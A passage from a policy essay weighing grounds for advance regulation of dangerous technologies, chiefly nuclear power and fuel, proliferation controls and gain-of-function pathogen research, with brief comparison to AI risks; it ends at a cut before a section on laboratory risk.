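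Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a related distinction between technologies that help people defend themselves and those that help them do harm. He introduced the idea in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technology in general while concentrating on the kinds that improve defence.

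This is a judgement about effects more than purposes. A treaty inspector asks why a laboratory is growing anthrax, while a follower of Buterin asks whether a new tool would help the anthrax grower more than the people making the vaccine. The definition is also a guide to what people should build first, and it doesn't settle what a government should restrict. Buterin is cautious about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, because of how severe the harm could be. He fears that building it in the wrong way could bring doom or irreversible human disempowerment. His preference for decentralisation also fits badly with control through a few chokepoints, since whoever holds a chokepoint gains power over everyone else.

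A technology can threaten the whole world without being a weapon. In a case study printed alongside Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss spraying sulphate particles into the high atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying might damage the climate in unexpected ways, and if it stopped suddenly the Earth might warm catastrophically fast. In principle, one nation or even one wealthy individual could start it. They might mean well, so the weapons-purpose rule would not stop them.

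### Controllability

The controllability ground allows ex ante control of things that are physical, scarce and traceable, because a government can guard only what it can find. It does not extend to ideas, software and common materials, where a rule would burden honest people and miss the dangerous ones.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows how much the world's safety from nuclear weapons has depended on the scarcity of their materials. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. Partly thanks to treaties and other nonproliferation work, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts don't believe that any terrorist group ever has. Bostrom then imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece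 of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could try to keep the secret, but other physicists would make the same discovery. A government could close physics departments, but their students would try to guess why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would still be everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, some by people who merely wanted to see what would happen.

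Beckstead and Ord think engineered pathogens already resemble this case more than they resemble plutonium. Engineering a virus takes much less knowledge and equipment than building a bomb, and they expect that a single undetected terrorist group might eventually manage it. They conclude that governments need more research, better intelligence and adaptable regulation.

Bostrom's easy bomb is a counterexample to controllability as a ground for an exception. If only scarce things qualify, an invention as dangerous as the easy bomb does not. Controllability is also not enough by itself, since a government could easily track cathedral organs but has no reason to license them. It is best understood as a filter that an advocate applies after finding some other reason to worry about a technology.

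Bostrom draws the opposite lesson from the difficulty of controlling technology. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and many people have ordinary motives but a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

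Bostrom bases his exception on the severity of the harm, and he would have governments monitor people instead of materials where a dangerous thing is easy to make. General protection would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Few advocates of light-touch regulation could accept that, and More has objected to much milder global regulation because it could impose the most restrictive policies on everybody. He suggests industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards instead.

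Bostrom also makes narrower proposals, which are more interesting for a light-touch advocate. Instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine, a country could have a few closely monitored firms provide synthesis as a service. That would make an untraceable activity traceable, so how controllable a technology is depends partly on policy. The same issue arises with AI hardware. An anonymous commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that uranium enrichment is an industrial process, clearly separate from anything consumers do, whereas AI chips are somewhat optimised versions of what billions of people use. The objection doesn't depend on the commenter's expertise. A chip rule passes the filter only if officials can separate the large, expensive machines from the ones in people's homes.

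### National security

Libertarians who would abolish most government agencies usually still support having an army. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith called protecting society from violence and invasion by other societies the first duty of the sovereign. He also defended the Navigation Acts, which restricted foreign shipping, because he thought defence more important than wealth. The corresponding rule is that a government may control in advance anything that a hostile state or terrorist group could use to attack the country, or that would strengthen a rival's forces.

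Even someone committed to ex post remedies might accept this exception, and with good reason. Lawsuits can make manufacturers careful, but they have little effect on a foreign army. An enemy also looks for whatever weakness the last attack revealed, so learning from an attack doesn't steadily improve safety the way learning from a failed boiler does.

Making an exception for catastrophes that come from a single event is hard to reconcile with contempt for worst-case thinking. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, discussed Sunstein's remark that Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, seemed to endorse the same precautionary principle as environmentalists when he talked about terrorism. The blogger suggested that Cheney could reply that a catastrophic attack is a single event, whereas climate change builds up slowly. That distinguishes terrorism from climate change but not from an escaped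 virus, which could also come from a single event.

Encryption is a good counterexample to the national security ground because the controls covered something millions of people needed. Until 1996 the United States listed strong commercial encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials had a real security reason, since foreign governments could use the software to hide their messages. The same kind of software now protects ordinary card payments. Nearly every useful technology helps an army somehow, so this ground can justify controls on almost anything unless it also sets a minimum for how much the technology must help.

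### Public funding

The mildest ground lets a government refuse to fund dangerous work without forbidding it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. It reasoned that the government may fund one activity and not another without preventing anyone from pursuing the other with their own money. A libertarian can defend the refusal more simply, by arguing that taxpayers never agreed to fund the work.

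An advocate can therefore oppose a grant for a risky experiment and still oppose any ban on it. But the risk doesn't depend on who funds the experiment. In 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, a disease that doesn't normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice with immunity to the original. By 2003 a team led by Mark Buller had reached 100%, though it also found therapies that protected the mice. Suppose that a private foundation paid for the same experiment on a human virus. Someone who objected only to public funding would have no grounds to oppose it, even though the virus would be just as deadly if it escaped.

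### What each ground predicts

The table applies the five rules to the six cases. "Control" means the ground supports ex ante control, and "free" means it gives no reason for such control. The severity column assumes the feared disaster is credible.

| Case | Severity | Weapons purpose | Controllability | National security | Public funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Control | Control weapons-grade material; reactor fuel free | Control | Control | Private owners free |
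| Power reactors | Safety rules, no ban | Free | Control would work | Free at home; control exports that could help a bomb programme | End subsidies at most |
| Pathogen enhancement | Control | Free unless meant for a weapon | Control laboratories and DNA orders; published methods free | Control what an attacker could use | Withhold grants; private work free |
| AI misuse | Control models that could help someone kill on a mass scale | Free, unless the model is built as a weapon | Control models that firms host; copied models free | Control what hostile states and terrorists could use | Free, unless government pays |
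| AI misalignment | Control | Free | Control large training runs at most | No clear prediction | Free, unless government pays |
| AI chips | Control, if it helps to prevent an AI disaster | Free | Control specialised chips; consumer chips free | Control exports to rivals; free at home | Conditions on subsidies at most |

Reactors and fissile material have different entries under severity because a ban on reactors would sacrifice a great deal of electricity, while strict accounting for plutonium would sacrifice almost nothing. Sunstein's question about sacrifice therefore favours containment and siting rules for reactors over prohibition. The entry for reactors under controllability means only that control would work, since reactors are big, few and hard to hide. Someone who uses controllability as a filter still has to explain why reactors are dangerous enough to need control.

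AI misuse and misalignment can involve the same model, but the grounds for an exception apply to them differently. A group that trained a model specifically to design nerve agents would fall under weapons purpose. That ground can't cover misalignment, because no developer intends a model to be misaligned. National security can support opposite conclusions about misalignment. Officials might fear an AI system that nobody can control as they would fear an invader, or they might fear that slowing domestic firms would let a rival build the same system first. In practice, a security argument about misalignment depends mostly on which of these outcomes an official thinks is more likely.

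An advocate's ground for an exception is clearest when no other ground would lead to the same position. An advocate who wants to stop chips from reaching a rival country, but opposes any rule on the same chips at home, is almost certainly relying on national security. One who wants to end grants for pathogen enhancement but leave private laboratories alone is relying on public funding as the ground. Support for controls on misalignment points to severity, possibly limited to risks that can be controlled. Someone who requires both severity and controllability would accept licences for plutonium and perhaps for very large training runs, but would give up on controlling software that anyone can copy, however dangerous it became.

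Which exceptions a person makes also depends on their beliefs about the facts. Two people can both rely on severity and disagree about AI, without either being inconsistent, because only one of them finds misalignment credible. The other has a good reason to dismiss it if the mechanism doesn't work, but not merely because no such catastrophe has happened, since the same argument would dismiss a global nuclear war.

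## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Many light-touch advocates want governments to keep nuclear weapons from spreading but loosen the rules on nuclear power stations. The first aim, called nonproliferation, also covers the materials and knowledge needed to make weapons. Nonproliferation controls can affect nuclear power because, although a power reactor can't explode like a bomb, reactors and bombs both depend on uranium or plutonium, and some of the same factories serve both. An advocate who holds both positions therefore has to say where the control of weapons stops.

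### Two systems of control

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties (Pandey, 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*). The treaty counts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. All the other parties promise never to make or acquire such weapons, and they accept safeguards, a system of inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors count a country's nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the government's declarations. They hope to notice if enough material for a bomb goes missing, early enough for other countries to react.

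In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* stresses that the article also obliges every party to facilitate the exchange of equipment, material and information for peaceful use.

Most of the inspectors' work concerns fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Ordinary power stations use fuel with 3 to 5%. Governments class uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched and treat it as directly usable in weapons. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside any uranium reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

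Exporting countries add their own limits. The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on what they will sell and to whom. American companies can sell reactors only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, called a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. These agreements usually restrict what the buyer may do with the fuel.

Reactor licensing exists mainly to protect people from accidents and radiation. An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a reactor, even one for testing. It submits a design and a safety analysis, and NRC staff question both. The company pays for the staff's time. Crawford (2021), a writer in the progress studies movement, put the rate at close to $300 an hour.

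The NRC bases its radiation limits on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. On this model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the total dose, however small the dose is and however slowly a person receives it. International radiation experts commonly assume about a 5% chance of death per sievert, the unit of dose. At Three Mile Island, about two million people nearby received an average of 2 millirem, or 0.00002 sieverts. The model then predicts

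$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00002 \times 0.05 = 2 \text{ deaths.}$$

About 400,000 of the same two million people would be expected to die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the two extra deaths.

If every radiation dose carries some risk, meeting a fixed limit isn't enough, so operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The dispute over reactor regulation is largely about what regulators now consider reasonable.

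### The case against the reactor rules

In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, the interview in which he requires all five of his conditions at once, Thierer calls nuclear power the "ultimate example" of excessive precaution and says the United States has in effect regulated it out of existence. That is an exaggeration, since reactors still supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2019, but it is close to the truth about new construction. The scientist J. Storrs Hall makes a similar complaint in *Where Is My Flying Car?* In his 2022 draft for Technology Liberation Front, Thierer quotes Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, which is the tendency of costs to fall as an industry builds more.

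The most detailed version comes from Jack Devanney, an engineer with a commercial interest in the outcome because his company, ThorCon, designs reactors. Crawford summarised Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* without endorsing all of it. In most industries, each doubling of output cuts costs by 10 to 25%. American reactors followed that pattern until about 1970, when their costs began to rise. Devanney calculates that a plant built for $2.50 per watt could sell electricity at 3.5 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than coal at 5 cents or gas at 7 to 8. South Korea was still building plants for about $2.50 per watt in 2013, while American plants cost two to three times as much.

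Devanney blames LNT first. He argues that cells repair broken DNA but make far more mistakes when many breaks occur at once, so a dose spread over years should do less harm than the same dose received in an afternoon. His most striking example is Albert Stevens, a patient whom doctors injected with plutonium after wrongly diagnosing terminal cancer. Stevens received 64 sieverts over more than twenty years and died of heart failure at 79. A tenth of that dose would have killed him if he had received it all at once. His case is good evidence that the timing of a dose matters, but one case is little evidence of how often small doses cause cancer. Crawford adds that the researchers whose studies Devanney cites do not always agree with his interpretation.

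The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate Requirements That Nuclear Energy Permitting Meet Global Standards for Nuclear Regulation* defends LNT as a model with broad international support and long, detailed studies behind it. The argument is hard to settle because, at doses like those in the Three Mile Island calculation, the predicted effects are too small to observe, so nobody can confirm them or rule them out.

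Devanney argues that, whatever the biology, ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. If regulators treat any safety measure as reasonable while nuclear power costs about as much as its rivals, every saving an engineer finds gives them a reason to demand more safety. This is a claim about how regulators behave, and their written guidance is less open-ended. In 2022 the NRC valued avoiding a dose at about $5,200 per person-rem, which at a 5% risk per sievert comes to roughly $10 million per expected death avoided. That is close to the value other American agencies put on a life. Devanney needs to show that actual decisions went far beyond this figure, and some of his examples suggest they did. Workers in Idaho once dug up half a mile of road because a forklift had dribbled pool water on it. The new road surface contained natural thorium and was more radioactive than the old one.

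He also thinks the licensing rules prevent people from learning by trial and error. Reviewers worried that boron might not circulate properly in the emergency cooling system of NuScale's small reactor, and computer models didn't satisfy them. Devanney would build one and test it, but the company couldn't get a licence for a test reactor until it had resolved such questions on paper. Paper analysis also misses things. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama checked a seal with a candle and set fire to the control cables, which probably no analyst had listed as a possible accident.

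The public-health argument compares nuclear power with the fuels people burn instead. Estimates collected by Our World in Data put deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt plant running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, producing that much electricity would cause about 195 deaths a year with coal and about one death every four years with nuclear power. The coal figure comes from European plants that economists studied in the 2000s, and plants with better filters kill fewer people, but a difference of several hundredfold leaves a lot of room for error.

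Closing nuclear reactors can cause deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's phase-out after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that forgoing nuclear power causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year in some countries.

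Devanney wants the nuclear industry to stop promising that a serious release will almost never happen, and expects about one per 3,000 reactor-years. Three disasters in slightly under 15,000 reactor-years would suggest a lower rate, but Fukushima alone melted three cores, so counting reactors instead of disasters gives his figure. Crawford writes in a summary that a world running mostly on nuclear power would have an accident every few years, but accidents would probably be more frequent. About 440 reactors now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, so supplying half would take some 2,200 reactors of today's size, which at Devanney's rate would have an accident about every sixteen months. Devanney thinks people could accept that, as they accept plane crashes, because each accident is limited and teaches engineers something. This argument applies Wildavsky's theory of safety to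 nuclear power, though Robert Goodin thought nuclear accidents were too large for that theory.

### How much of the cost is regulation

The public-health argument supports deregulation only if regulation is what stops companies from building nuclear plants. Drawing on the same account of Devanney's book, the economist John Cochrane (2021) wrote, "Regulation killed this industry." Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* puts most of the blame on the increase in regulation after Three Mile Island, relying on a study of seven countries by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus.

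Nordhaus defends that study's findings in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which he co-founded. American reactors under construction during the accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures exclude interest during construction, so the rise reflects more than the interest paid while waiting for permission. An earlier jump followed a 1971 federal court ruling in the Calvert Cliffs case that reactor licensing had to comply fully with a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for about two years, and later plants took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more.

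One weakness of the comparison before and after Three Mile Island is that projects already in trouble in March 1979 were more likely to finish late and so fall into the expensive group. But there is direct evidence that rules changed during construction. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that the number of regulatory guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, government auditors found 23 changes that made builders tear out or add something. The owners had expected to finish the plant in 1973 for $300 million, but it opened in 1981 at a cost of $1.7 billion.

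In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that costs rose to 2.15 times their previous level with each doubling of total capacity. Because averaging different designs might hide some that got cheaper, they also analyzed the four most common standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

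One study divided the cost of a standard nuclear plant design into 61 accounts and traced how each changed between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision, made up 72% of the increase. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected.

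Regulation may have caused more than 28% of the rise, because some of its effects appear as indirect costs, such as the work of an engineer redrawing pipes to meet a new rule. In 1988, the Department of Energy's cost analysts listed explanations for the indirect costs, starting with the growth of safety rules and including rework, changing designs and managers preoccupied with inspectors. They also listed designers who gave builders too little time to prepare. Regulation probably caused a large part of the increase, but nobody has cleanly separated its share from that of bad management.

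Nordhaus accepts that there were several causes, including inflation, a lack of standard designs, and utilities that could pass their costs on to customers. He also points out, awkwardly for libertarians, that France, South Korea and China have the best records on cost, and that central authorities in each own and run much of the power system and the nuclear industry. He suggests that progressives should campaign for the French model. If he is right, cheap reactors can come from a patient state that builds many plants, which is far from permissionless innovation.

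Several of the proposed reforms would keep some ex ante control. Devanney would replace ALARA with fixed dose limits and let companies test reactors under the supervision of a regulator with the power to shut them down. He would also fund the NRC through a tax on nuclear electricity, so that its revenue would grow with the industry. FREOPP's *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Energy Regulation*, a think-tank proposal, similarly ties increases in the regulator's budget to increases in nuclear capacity. Both funding plans would give a safety regulator a financial reason to approve plants. Congress broke up the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated the industry.

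Replacing nuclear licensing entirely with lawsuits after accidents would also require raising or removing the cap on nuclear liability. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and the limit is now roughly $16 billion. A company that can't lose more than that has less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

### Whether the two positions are consistent

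According to Wildavsky's theory, people can learn from an accident like Three Mile Island, which had no health effects that long-term studies could detect, but not from a nuclear war. An advocate of permissionless innovation can therefore support both looser rules on radiation doses and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because shortening a Nuclear Regulatory Commission review or adopting a different dose model doesn't give anyone a nuclear weapon.

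Nuclear power and nuclear weapons overlap in the supply of fuel. In *A Desecrated Pledge*, Devanney grants that a civilian programme can conceal a weapons programme or provide a cover story for one, and that enrichment is "obviously dual-use". A power reactor could also in theory supply weapons-grade plutonium, but he says that nearly all the weapons states chose special-purpose reactors because using power reactors is difficult and expensive.

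He accepts the treaty's original bargain, under which a country that gives up the bomb and opens everything to inspectors may enrich uranium and recycle fuel as it likes. On his reading, Iran was entitled to its enrichment plants but broke the treaty by obstructing inspectors and linking enrichment to a weapons programme. He rejects the export limits, arguing that the Nuclear Suppliers Group maintains a cartel in violation of Article IV and that 123 agreements require countries to sign away their rights. He also believes that any country that wants a bomb can get one, and that only force can stop it.

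That last belief weakens his support for inspection, because detecting a weapons programme is of little use unless somebody will act on the warning. Defenders of export limits disagree with him about how much warning there would be. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* argues that inspectors can't reliably detect the diversion of material from a fuel plant in time to prevent a bomb. It also argues that the treaty doesn't guarantee a right to make fuel, since some countries tried and failed to add a right to the whole fuel cycle. Devanney cites William Foster, who led the American delegation and told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment under safeguards would not in itself violate the treaty. The two accounts are compatible, because a treaty can allow something without guaranteeing a right to it.

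The American government has publicly taken the stricter view. Henry Sokolski, the centre's director, reported in May 2026 that the US representative at the treaty's review conference had called any right to enrich uranium "imaginary".

### High-assay fuel

Many new reactor designs need uranium enriched to more than 5% but less than 20%, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Small cores lose many neutrons, and richer fuel makes up for the loss. Designers usually want 19.75%, just under the 20% at which uranium counts as highly enriched.

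Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the 20% limit is too high because uranium enriched to well below that level could make a practical weapon. They noted that in 1954, after studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the Atomic Energy Commission considered uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% usable in a weapon if there was enough of it. Regulators nevertheless exempted all uranium under 20% from their strictest security rules. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that the exemption did little harm while only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts. Some of the new power reactors would each hold many tonnes of it.

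They asked for a new study by weapons-laboratory experts, with independent review. In the meantime, they favoured keeping the enrichment of power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12% or, if companies go higher, guarding the fuel like weapons-grade material. American rules aim to detect a theft of HALEU early, while the rules for weapons-grade material aim to prevent one. They were most worried about exports, and wrote that if HALEU became a standard fuel without further controls, countries that held it would be only days from a bomb.

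Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubted that the formula behind this claim holds for such dilute material, and thought Kemp and colleagues had treated a very difficult project as manageable. Their stronger objection was about costs. Kemp and colleagues claimed that a 10 to 12% enrichment threshold would have only "modest economic consequences" for many designs, and cited a workshop on microreactors, the smallest class of power reactor. But fast reactors, which have attractive safety features, need enrichment above 12% if they run on uranium. Under the limit, their owners would have to give them up or switch to plutonium, which could make proliferation easier.

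The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, replied that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than sixty years without evidence of diversion. This doesn't answer the article, which had already attributed that record to the small quantities involved, and one power reactor could hold far more fuel than the research reactors did. The society also objected, reasonably, that the United States shouldn't change an international threshold by itself.

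The fuel's form also matters. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* (Forsberg and Kadak, 2025) concluded that reactors using fresh HALEU in tiny coated particles need no more security than ordinary reactors. Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, still argued in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) that nobody had adequately considered the risks of moving whole fleets of reactors to HALEU. Both sides wanted an official evaluation. Jill Hruby, who then led the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, wrote in a letter (NNSA, 2025) that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies.

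An advocate of light-touch regulation can accept part of the article's case without accepting the enrichment limit. The limit would end some designs, whereas stricter guarding would let all of them continue at a higher cost. This comparison follows from Sunstein's question about how much is lost by taking a precaution. But guards protect fuel from thieves, not from a foreign government that decides to use its own fuel for weapons, so the safety of HALEU exports would still depend on inspections and on who the buyer is.

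Public money also helped create HALEU. The article lists up to $4 billion in federal money for two demonstration reactors, $700 million to develop supplies and another $2.72 billion to support enriched-uranium production, including HALEU. The public funding ground would cover these subsidies, but not a company that enriched uranium with its own money.

### Plutonium and reprocessing

Reprocessing raises the same problem more sharply, because its product can go into a weapon without enrichment. Spent fuel is so radioactive that thieves could hardly handle it, but separated plutonium gives off far less penetrating radiation and is much easier to move. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, and although President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981,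 no company has opened a commercial reprocessing plant there since.

Devanney thinks the Carter policy backfired. The administration also threatened to stop supplying fuel to countries that reprocessed, which he argues gave them a strong incentive to become self-sufficient. Supporters of reprocessing also expect it to reduce waste. Andersen (2026) calls reprocessing a promising field in the law-review survey *Nuclear Power, Energy Demand, & Climate Change*.

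Cosgrove and Read point out that the world already tolerates the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel, since eliminating the risk would probably mean giving up uranium-based nuclear power. This argument is sound for plutonium that stays in the fuel, but separating it, known as reprocessing, is an extra step that most reactors don't need. Uranium has turned out to be plentiful, so reactor owners have lost little by not recycling spent fuel. A ban on private reprocessing would give up much less than a ban on reactors, at least while uranium stays cheap and storing the waste remains safe.

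### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress accepted part of the case against reactor rules in the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act lowers the NRC's hourly fees for advanced reactors, sets deadlines for some applications at existing sites and directs the commission to state in its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The commissioners adopted a new mission statement in January 2025. The act also increases scrutiny of some exports by requiring the NRC to notify Congress when it licenses certain sensitive exports to countries that haven't accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections.

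President Trump went much further with four executive orders on 23 May 2025. The order on the NRC gives the commission at most eighteen months to decide on new reactors. It requires the commission to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed radiation limits, as Devanney had proposed. Another order directs the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors outside the NRC's usual licensing, which also resembles Devanney's plan. The president asked for a national policy on reprocessing and a way to give industry surplus weapons plutonium for reactor fuel. He told diplomats to pursue at least twenty new 123 agreements.

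Critics objected on both safety and proliferation grounds. In a November 2025 report, Guerra and Khlaaf argued that officials were using a supposed AI arms race to justify weaker reactor rules, and that the public could receive more radiation without a clear benefit. Alan Kuperman wrote in *U.S. Nuclear Energy Plans Could Proliferate Weapons* that the White House had embraced "bomb-prone" fuel technology.

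The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 1/29/26* (2026) carried a report that the administration had secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules. If it did, the secrecy conflicts with the reformers' own reasoning. Devanney wants the industry to copy aviation, where workers report mistakes and investigators study every crash. But outsiders can't learn much from a reactor if they don't know which rules its operators followed.

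Only Congress can repeal the ADVANCE Act, but a later president could revoke the executive order. As of early October 2026, the NRC had until 23 November to finish rewriting its rules under that order. The Atomic Energy Act still requires the commission to protect public health and safety.

### Who considered proliferation, and on what ground

Of these writers, Devanney discusses proliferation at the greatest length and is the only one to defend a position on enrichment, reprocessing and exports together. Crawford listed the omission of weapons among the gaps in the book he was reviewing. Thierer gave the subject one sentence in his 2022 draft, writing that governments must limit nuclear technology "to some degree" even outside military use because misuse could be so dangerous. Nordhaus's article is about costs and doesn't mention weapons, so it doesn't show what he thinks about them.

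Devanney's position comes closest to the weapons-purpose ground. He would leave peaceful enrichment free and forbid weapons, with inspectors to tell one from the other. That line is hard to police because a government can quickly change its purpose without changing its enrichment plant. The Trump administration's positions fit the national security ground better. It wants to promote reprocessing at home but denies that other countries have a right to enrich. A rule based on the danger of the material would not justify treating the two so differently.

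The case for easing restrictions on reactors while still controlling weapons is strongest when it rests on both severity and controllability. A nuclear attack is far worse than a reactor accident, which is a reason to accept expensive precautions against attacks and to weigh reactor precautions more carefully. Bomb material is also scarce enough for governments to guard. On this view, ordinary reactor fuel needs little beyond accounting and inspection, while separated plutonium belongs under strict control. So does HALEU in bomb-sized quantities, unless the weapons laboratories show that the *Science* paper is wrong.

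Thierer's strictest test would not justify limits on civilian nuclear technology, for the same reasons that it seems not to cover his own example of uranium. His willingness to accept such limits makes more sense if he is relying on how bad the harm would be.

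## Gain-of-function research and other work on dangerous pathogens

Since COVID-19, several writers who usually oppose precaution have called for governments to control gain-of-function research before anything goes wrong. Most experiments that give an organism a new ability are harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. These writers object to the few that make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more often. The economist Scott Sumner, who held a chair at the Mercatus Center, where Thierer wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, took this view in *Which laboratory is responsible matters little*, a June 2021 post on his blog TheMoneyIllusion. He wrote that regulators were probably far too cautious about nuclear power and "nowhere near risk averse enough" about research on viruses.

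### The bird flu experiments

The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu that in the early 2000s killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Scientists feared it would evolve to spread easily and stay just as deadly. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains, two laboratories wanted to find the genetic changes that would let it spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for those changes in wild viruses. The laboratories did this by making viruses with those changes.

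Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, combined H5N1 with H1N1, a flu virus that already infects people. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both teams had subcontracts under a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

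An American advisory board asked both teams to hold back their papers, because a terrorist might use them as instructions. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that the board had first suggested removing some details, but that compromise failed and it had to choose between full publication and none. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in 2012. Flu researchers meanwhile announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

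Anthony Fauci, Francis Collins and Gary Nabel, then senior NIH officials, defended the ferret research, saying that making a potentially dangerous virus in a laboratory can yield important information when so much about natural viruses is uncertain (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021). Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) opposed this view in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, citing the Nuremberg Code, the rules on medical experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The code allows an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits outweigh the risk and nobody can get them by safer means. Showing that the ferret research was useful would therefore not be enough to justify it if scientists could have learned nearly as much from a safer study.

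### Withholding money and banning the work

In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required the Department of Health and Human Services to weigh the risks and benefits of such projects. Neither decision made any experiment illegal, and a scientist with private funding could have continued throughout the pause.

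The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes both kinds of control. The government regulates "select agents", a list of dangerous germs and toxins, and a laboratory must register to hold them regardless of who funds it. For most other work, the government relies on guidance and on conditions that agencies attach to grants. In 2022, for example, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. When critics asked why the NIH had not reviewed the plan, the university answered in part that it had paid for the experiments itself.

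Withholding federal money still stops a great deal of research, because much academic virology depends on it, including work abroad such as Fouchier's. A real ban would need a law with penalties that also covered companies, foundations and universities spending their own funds.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

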